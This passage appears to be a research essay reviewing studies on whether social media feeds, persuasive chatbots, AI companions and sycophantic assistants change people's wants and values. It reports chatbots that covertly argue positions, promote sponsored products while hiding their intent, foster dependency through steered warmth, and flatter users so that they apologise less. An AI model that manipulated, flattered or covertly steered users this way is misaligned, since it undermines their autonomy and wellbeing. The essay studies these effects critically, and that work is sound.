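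This is good evidence that a large part of what engagement training rewards is not what people would choose for themselves, but weaker evidence about whether feeds create wants. In the model, the basic appeal of the apps is fixed, so any lasting effect of past use counts as habit, much as Stigler and Becker would count it as capital. The gradual return towards old levels of use looks more like a habit than a permanent change in taste, though confirming this would have required a longer follow-up.

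An earlier trial is harder to interpret. In 2018 Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards these people used Facebook less than the control group and asked for less money to give it up again. Their habit may have weakened, or they may have found out that they didn't miss it much. If the second explanation is right, their preference for Facebook had partly been a mistaken belief about life without it.

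A feed can also defeat its user's wishes without changing her interests. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for longer when the singer is on, so a service that maximises listening time plays more of him. In Shirali's mathematical model, she can correct this by refusing his songs often enough, but only if she cares enough about what the service will play later in the session to make that sacrifice now. A button that lets her signal her dislike with an extra click makes this much easier. If feeds mostly work this way, better controls would solve much of the problem, though they would help less if the service had changed what she wanted to signal.

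### Years of exposure, teenagers and whole populations

Nearly everyone in these trials had already used social media for years, so switching off a feed for six weeks reveals little about how those years had affected them. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of earlier use. They found no sign that their results differed between new and long-standing Facebook users, which slightly eases this concern. But people who joined recently may differ from early users in other ways, and most of their friends had been on Facebook for years.

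Cunningham, who worked as an economist at Facebook and Twitter, tries to estimate the size of the effect in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* Affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, while the Meta trials found effects of less than 0.03. But the trials changed only part of each participant's own feed for a short time. Allowing roughly for this, he thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than the trials measured, which would be at most 0.6 standard deviations, or about half of the growth. He also says the trials are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth, but he doubts that it did, because polarisation began rising about 20 years before social media existed, much of the later growth was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

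The trials also studied adults, and the average participant in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment was about 50. People's traits are less settled in their teens than after 25, so a feed that barely affects a 50-year-old's opinions might have a larger effect on what a 14-year-old wants to look like, own or become. None of these experiments measured such wants, even in adults, so the evidence is weakest for teenagers, the group whose wants feeds could most plausibly shape.

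Finally, a trial that changes one person's feed does not change her friends, newspapers or politicians. Suppose engagement-based ranking has led politicians to be ruder, and everyone has come to expect it. People in the control group live with those politicians too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They reasonably expect that changing a whole platform would have a larger effect than changing individual feeds, partly because people who post would adapt to the new ranking, but their experiment could not test this.

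The spread of Facebook across American universities between 2004 and 2006 came closer to such a test, because the site reached whole campuses at once, and different campuses at different times. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. They found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, apparently in part because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had no modern ranked feed in those years, and the surveys measured distress, not wants. But students who start comparing their lives with everyone else's may well begin to want different things, and the same design could have detected that if the surveys had included questions about wants.

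## Whether persuasion by chatbots reaches values or stops at beliefs

A chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one, unlike a feed, which can only select from what other people have posted. Researchers have run many experiments on chatbots instructed to persuade people, and the chatbots usually succeed. But most of these experiments measured political opinions, which can change without any change in the values behind them.

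As with Ruth's decision not to apply for the headship, a person's answer alone doesn't show whether their beliefs or their values have changed. Suppose Ruth supports her school's proposal to ban phones. A chatbot might turn her against the ban by telling her that bans elsewhere made no difference to learning, or by convincing her that her pupils' freedom matters more than she thought. In a survey with questions only about the ban, she would give the same answer in both cases.

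### Facts and political opinions

Some experiments measured beliefs alone. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs and so resist evidence. The drop does not indicate that the participants' values changed, since they presumably wanted to know the truth both before and after the discussion.

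Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested opinions on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. In two comparisons, conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

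Models that the researchers told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, persuaded people less than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about a person added only 0.43 points on average.

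A defender of the stability view could fairly cite these results, because persuasion that depends on the number of factual claims looks like persuasion through beliefs. But reading twenty facts about hospital waiting lists and none about taxes may also lead a person to give waiting lists more weight. About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but accuracy for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods had an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

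Hause Lin and colleagues studied preferences between candidates in a paper in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they matched 2,306 Americans with chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, and ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by up to 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one participant in ten in those two countries changed their voting intention, and one in 25 in the United States.

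Policy arguments again worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities, and the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Most people prefer a candidate as a means to something else they want, so a voter who learns something new about a candidate's plans can switch sides and still want the same lower prices or better schools.

### Opinions that people help to write

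The influence of writing assistants is harder to explain by facts alone. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those without the assistant to write a paragraph supporting the side it favoured, and their opinions in a survey afterwards shifted the same way.

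*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 2,582 people and to questions that involve values more directly, such as whether the death penalty should be legal. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants didn't realise it had influenced them. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* (Particle.news) reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Warning people that the assistant might be biased made no meaningful difference.

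Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) note in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that the interactive assistant also moved people more than the same suggestions did as static text. Since the content was the same, the extra effect can't come from information alone. Part of the reason may be that people adopt positions they have written down, as participants in the choice blindness experiments adopted positions they had argued for. This can't be the whole explanation if people who rejected the suggestions moved too. Participants were surveyed straight after writing, so the results don't show whether anyone still held the new view of the death penalty a month later.

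### Buying, signing and giving

Survey answers have no real consequences for the people who give them, so some researchers have measured choices that do. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked these books higher, 22% of people chose one, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among people who talked to the unlabelled chatbot, 22% noticed any bias. A version with instructions to hide its intent persuaded fewer people (41% chose a sponsored book), but only 15% noticed any bias.

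The researchers then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, and the search page and the chatbots did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots produced real conviction, because people wanted the promoted books as much as others wanted books they had chosen freely. That inference is reasonable, but most participants still preferred the dollar. A reader who came for a good thriller probably still wanted one, but had a new belief about which book that was.

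After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the proportion of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. For most of those who had kept their book, wanting it evidently no longer depended on believing the recommendation was impartial.

People can also change how they act politically without changing what they want. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot urged each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant giving a name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in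 the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was significant. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The chatbot therefore got many people to act on something they already wanted, so signing was worse evidence of changed values here than a survey answer.

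In an experiment described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Those systems were trying to persuade, whereas Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested a chatbot instructed only to advise. Some of their 572 participants had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first discussed it with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of several pounds.

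The chatbot's advice didn't move people, even though they rated it more convincing than the human advice, possibly because it mostly went along with them. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested to users averaged £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. If Ruth's assistant behaved like this, it probably repeated whichever view of the headship she was already leaning towards.

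### Moral judgements and value priorities

A few experiments since the beginning of 2026 have tried to measure something closer to values. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with one that kept the conversation off morality. Where the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed.

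The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway. The comparison acts would not reveal this tendency, because their average mixed high ratings with low ones. The researchers report further analyses that ruled out this explanation, but the evidence would have been more convincing if the chatbot had also pushed some ratings away from the middle. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts also changed much less consistently than their ratings did. If a woman's standard for nepotism had really become stricter, she would probably want more punishment for it too.

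In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a general standard. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing someone, and the other from what would do the most good overall. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas again on their own.

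The researchers used a method that estimates separately how much a person relies on rules and on consequences. In some dilemmas, a harmful act would do no good overall, so both ways of thinking condemn it. In others, the harm would prevent a greater one, so they conflict. In the usual form of the method,

$$C = p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{conflict}}, \qquad R = \frac{p_{\text{conflict}}}{1 - C}$$

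Here each p is the proportion of harmful acts that a person rejects in one kind of dilemma, C is her reliance on consequences and R is her reliance on rules. Suppose she rejects 90% of the acts where the two ways of thinking agree and 60% where they conflict. Then C is 0.3 and R is about 0.86. If she later rejects only 40% of the acts where they conflict, C rises to 0.5 and R falls only to 0.8. She now cares more about consequences than she did before, and only slightly less about rules.

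Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other one unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their reliance on rules and 0.98 in their reliance on consequences. Practice with the dilemmas alone is unlikely to produce such a selective change. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so they may partly have remembered the conclusions they had reached with the chatbot. In a second experiment, the shifts also extended to views on social and political policies, which suggests that people had learned more than a set of answers. Among the persuasion experiments, these results support the shaping view most strongly, but few people go through 20 moral dilemmas in a row with an assistant built to defend one theory.

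Reasons seem to matter here too. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations with reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as human social pressure did, while those without reasons had less influence. Moral arguments may therefore work partly as facts do, by raising considerations a person had missed. But someone who accepts an argument about which considerations count has changed a standard she judges by, even if for good reasons.

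Rahman and colleagues measured values directly with Schwartz's questionnaire. They had 200 Americans write advice on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each one, participants completed a different third of the questionnaire. 150 of them discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written summary. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

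People who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the readers, mainly by giving more importance to achievement and power. Their concern for other people hardly fell when measured without adjusting for each person's average rating. After the third dilemma, for which nobody had a chatbot, the researchers found no clear difference between the groups.

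Even the fastest-changing value in the Dutch panel would have taken about 19 years to shift by 0.4 standard deviations. A real change in values of that size would not disappear during a task of about six minutes. More likely, the conversation brought some values to mind and the next dilemma brought others. Even so, a person may make a lasting decision during those few minutes. Ruth might have been more likely to apply for the headship if she had filled in the form straight after such a conversation.

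### How much of the change remains

The experiments with follow-ups measured different things over different periods. The American figure for candidates comes from News Central TV.

| What changed | Level | Experiment | Time to follow-up | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Belief | Costello and colleagues | Two months | Nearly all |
| Opinions on British policies | Opinion | Hackenburg and colleagues | One month | 36–42% (GPT-4o) |
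| Preference between US candidates | Opinion | Lin and colleagues | One month | About a third |
| Judgements of particular acts | Moral judgement | Teng and colleagues | Two weeks | All |
| Reliance on rules | Moral standard | Lyu and colleagues | Two weeks | About 60% of the difference between groups |
| Reliance on consequences | Moral standard | Lyu and colleagues | Two weeks | About three quarters of the difference |
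| Importance of personal values | Value | Rahman and colleagues | The next task | None detectable |

These experiments don't establish that values return to their earlier state faster than opinions do, because the chatbots in all of them except Rahman and colleagues' were trying to persuade people. None of the experiments had a chatbot argue for a value, such as the importance of ambition, and then measured that value with a standard questionnaire a month later.

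The changes in political opinion fade, which is some evidence that chatbots changed people's beliefs rather than their values. If a person supports a policy because of ten facts she heard, her support will weaken as she forgets them. If she had come to care about something new, forgetting the facts should matter less. But her support could also fade because she has since talked to friends who disagree, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

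### When nobody assigns the topic

Long before these experiments, several researchers had argued that persuasion is much harder than people fear. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier wrote in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe, look for good reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. He concluded that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

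The results on chatbots fit part of his theory. People respond to facts and reasons more than to rhetorical techniques, as careful listeners would. They are also harder to influence when told that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 British participants. But warnings did little for the people choosing books or writing with a biased assistant. Few people can check twenty claims during a nine-minute conversation. People also cannot guard against an influence they do not notice, and most of the readers and writers did not notice it.

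In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay later argued on similar grounds that fears about AI and elections were exaggerated, because voters pay little attention to political messages and AI does not increase the attention they have available.

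In the chatbot experiments that found effects of 10 points, researchers paid people to talk about politics, so the results don't necessarily refute this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both paid political conversations and conversations on topics people chose, in the same group of people. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it regularly, letting them choose what to discuss. For one group, the assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

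After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same period and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers calculated that in a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21 points.

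The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity is not the full explanation, because people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages but were no more persuaded. This may be because a passing remark is much weaker than an argument. The secret campaign also led the group to rate the assistant as slightly more biased and made them less willing to go on using it.

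The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while many people had last seen a secret argument days or weeks before. Among those with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the secret campaign's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The sceptics are therefore largely right so far about the political effects of ordinary use, although an effect of 1 percentage point could decide a close election.

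Their argument applies much less well to personal decisions, because the lack of interest that protects people from persuasion about politics doesn't extend to their own lives. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. An assistant trying to change Ruth's view of basic income would have to wait for a chance to mention it, but she brought up the headship herself most weeks. She wanted to discuss it at length, which is when chatbots persuade best.

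Maier and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to Ruth's situation, because participants asked a chatbot for advice about a decision of their own, and the chatbot had no instructions to steer them. The researchers found no clear effect, but each participant had only one conversation, which lasted about four minutes.

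## Whether long use of assistants and companions changes people

A single four-minute conversation is a poor guide to how a winter of them would affect someone like Ruth. The main trials of repeated personal use have lasted about a month, which is still short but long enough to see whether an effect builds up or wears off.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which American adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned people to choose their own topics, discuss a personal question each day (such as what they felt most grateful for), or discuss an impersonal one (such as how historical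 events shaped modern technology).

The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it. Emotional dependence is the closest to a new want, because the questions used to measure it come from a craving scale. They cover whether people feel they need the chatbot and whether being without it distresses them.

The groups ended up very similar. On the five-point dependence scale, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than people who used text, and people given personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own. Personal topics also left people 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale. Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because the researchers compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, even though the voices led people to talk longer.

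The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT changes people, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the time of year might explain both. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 finished and met the researchers' conditions, such as not missing three days in a row. People who found the chatbot dull or upsetting had good reason to quit or skip days, so the results may underrepresent them. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the month.

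### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to get more. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that she hardly enjoys any more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for the same gap between wanting and liking in people who talked regularly to a friendly chatbot.

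They needed a way to vary friendliness precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in these numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user's life. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

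Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At a λ of 1 the chatbot is very warm, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at a λ of 0.28.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants had a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. They also randomised whether people talked about their own lives or about British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

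The table compares people who had a warm chatbot (λ above 0) with people who had a cold one (λ below 0).

| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
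| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People's liking for the warm chatbot faded. In the first session, they found it 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, partly because they had come to like the cold one more. They also felt less understood over time. But their sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week, and grew faster with warmer chatbots. The warm chatbot did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health over the month.

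Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. A warm chatbot produced one extra case for every 23 people who used it, or about 4 in 100, so most of the 23% would probably have shown the pattern with a cold chatbot too. Some of the pattern may also be noise in people's answers. A warm chatbot combined with personal topics produced one extra case for every 11 people.

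Sadness is a doubtful measure of wanting, because someone can be sad at the end of a holiday without wanting another. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers therefore also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had only one conversation. But on average, people with warm chatbots said goodbye no more often than people with cold ones.

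The intention to seek AI companionship is a better measure. The 5.8-point difference is adjusted for people's initial interest, and a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Cold chatbots putting people off could explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because interest was higher after a month of conversations than after one, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to those two groups.

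Habit explains these results better than the stability view does. A defender of that view could say that these people had found a pleasant way to meet an old need for company, but the pleasure was fading and their loneliness had not improved. People who have done something every weekday for a month may want to continue simply because they are used to it, and the researchers asked them about the future before they had had a break. Asking again two months later could have shown whether the interest faded as a habit does.

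I think this is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can give people a new want. It is a small want for more of the same thing, and nothing in the trial suggests that anyone's values changed. It still matters for the argument about training, because ratings from a first conversation would favour the warm chatbot when its appeal is greatest, and a company that counted return visits might favour it too.

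### Whether lonely people choose chatbots or chatbots make people lonely

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.10 more points of dependence. But the researchers set only a minimum time, and participants decided how much longer to continue, so heavy use may have caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

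Studies of people who choose to use companions have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. A prediction of this kind can be accurate even if companions do people good. Suppose that out of 200 people, 100 are lonely and score 3 on a loneliness scale, while the other 100 score 1.5 (the numbers are invented). Sixty of the lonely people get a companion chatbot, compared with twenty of the others, and it lowers every user's score by 0.2. The average for users is then

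$$\frac{60 \times 2.8 + 20 \times 1.3}{80} \approx 2.4$$

and the average for everyone else is

$$\frac{40 \times 3 + 80 \times 1.5}{120} = 2.0$$

The users are lonelier than the non-users, although the chatbot helped every one of them.

Following the same people over time lets researchers check whether companion use or loneliness came first, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other. A divorce, for example, can lead someone to download a companion app and also make them lonelier over the following months.

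Experiments avoid this difficulty, but their results are mixed. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, though the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand.

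*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested the effect of giving up AI, for two weeks in a group of 306 people and for one day in a group of 319. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, which also had more contact with others. The evidence on loneliness is not strong (p = 0.028). Participants also knew they were giving up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see friends.

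These results are compatible, because a chatbot might relieve loneliness for an evening and still take up time that a person would have spent with friends. The deactivation experiment also somewhat supports the stability view. If people seek each other out again within two weeks of giving up AI, then AI has probably not destroyed their wish for human company.

### Advice that takes the user's side

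Ruth might also change because the assistant keeps telling her she is right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

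The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic version of the chatbot took their side and the other version did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

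In the other experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Sycophancy had the same effect on the judgements of participants who were told that a person had written the reply. A flattering friend may therefore do as much harm per conversation as a flattering chatbot, but friends flatter less often and are not always available.

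The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference must therefore come from people who felt worse about themselves after talking to a disapproving chatbot. The researchers left out a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

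The experiment also measured a judgement about one quarrel, straight after the conversation, so it can't show whether many such conversations would change someone's character. Suppose Ruth has snapped at a colleague and thinks that people should apologise when they are in the wrong. If an assistant persuades her that she was in the right, she won't apologise, but she still holds the same standard and has only changed her mind about whether it applies. If this happened every week for years, she might end up as someone who never apologises, whatever standard she professed, and her friends might well consider that a change in her character.

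*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer trial. Its 1,400 American participants either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, or had no sessions. The trial therefore had both comparisons that Cheng and colleagues lacked. The researchers conclude that flattery makes dealing with people feel harder and less satisfying.

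Stigler and Becker could explain this by saying that human company now takes Ruth more effort, while her taste for it is unchanged. But her friends are no more demanding than they were in September. If she now finds them tiring because an assistant has accustomed her to constant agreement, it is hard to say how that differs from liking their company less.

### Handing over a judgement

Experiments show how chatbots can affect people under conditions that researchers choose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary use, based on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

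The researchers looked for three kinds of conversation: those that could distort a user's beliefs, those in which a user left moral judgements to the assistant, and those in which a user left it decisions or actions that depend on values. Users asked whether they had behaved badly, whether a partner was manipulative and whether to leave. The assistant sometimes gave a confident verdict without asking what the user cared about, and users rarely disagreed. Other users had the assistant write their messages to a lover or relative word for word, then came back to ask what to say next.

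Two AI models, rather than people, read through the conversations. The smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. For moral judgements, occasionally asking for the assistant's opinion counted as mild, and systematically relying on it to decide right and wrong counted as severe. The researchers checked the ratings against human ones on a test set, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

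Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Two other severe kinds, in which users handed the assistant their moral judgements or their decisions or actions, each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one measure, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The rate for career conversations like Ruth's would probably fall in between.

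People can hand over a judgement without changing their values. They do it with doctors and priests, and someone who asks what an honest person would do in her position evidently still values honesty. The researchers therefore describe most of these conversations as only potentially harmful. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, for example by sending a message it had written, which they later regretted because it didn't sound like them. In 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs. The researchers found no case of a user adopting a value judgement that was not authentically their own.

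That last result is weak evidence for the stability view, because the method relied on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. It could detect only influence that people came to reject. If Ruth's ambition had faded over the winter and she approved of the change, she would have had nothing to complain about, and the method would have missed her case.

For privacy reasons, the researchers also examined each conversation separately. They couldn't see what a user had cared about a year earlier, what she did the following month or how she would have developed without Claude. Even a perfect reading of every transcript therefore couldn't show that Claude had changed what a user wanted.

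The analysis does support one part of the formal argument about training. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. These conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. The kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed, or people may have started trusting the assistant with more personal matters.

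### Whether people are becoming more alike

If millions of people consult the same few models, their choices might converge even if nobody changes dramatically. The Columbia psychologist Sandra Matz said of AI that "it homogenizes decisions" in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (June 2026). In its account of her research, Columbia Business School describes people who rely on AI agents as making choices that are less varied and more like other people's.

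The research itself is about the choices that agents make. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, began with 1,000 Facebook users. They gave GPT-4o pairs of pages that a user already followed and asked which one it would recommend. One version of the agent knew nothing about the user, while another had a profile of her. Both tended to pick the more popular page. The agent with the profile also concentrated its picks in fewer subjects, which the researchers measured with normalised entropy:

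$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}$$

Here k is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of choices in category i. Twelve films spread evenly over four genres score 1, and twelve from a single genre score 0. Nine thrillers and one film from each of the other three genres score about 0.6.

In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts for themselves, and then agents chose for them. The agent without a profile picked titles that were far more popular than people's own choices, though from a slightly wider range of subjects. The agent with a profile picked titles that were less popular than people's own choices, which made people look more distinctive, but its picks were more similar to one another, judging by a computer's comparison of the items. So "homogenizes" is a fair description of the first agent but only partly true of the second.

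In this study, people who chose for themselves saw the catalogue either in random order or sorted by ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were. Matz and colleagues did not test whether people who let an agent choose for them for a year would come to like what it chose. That seems possible, since people often grow fond of what they are used to.

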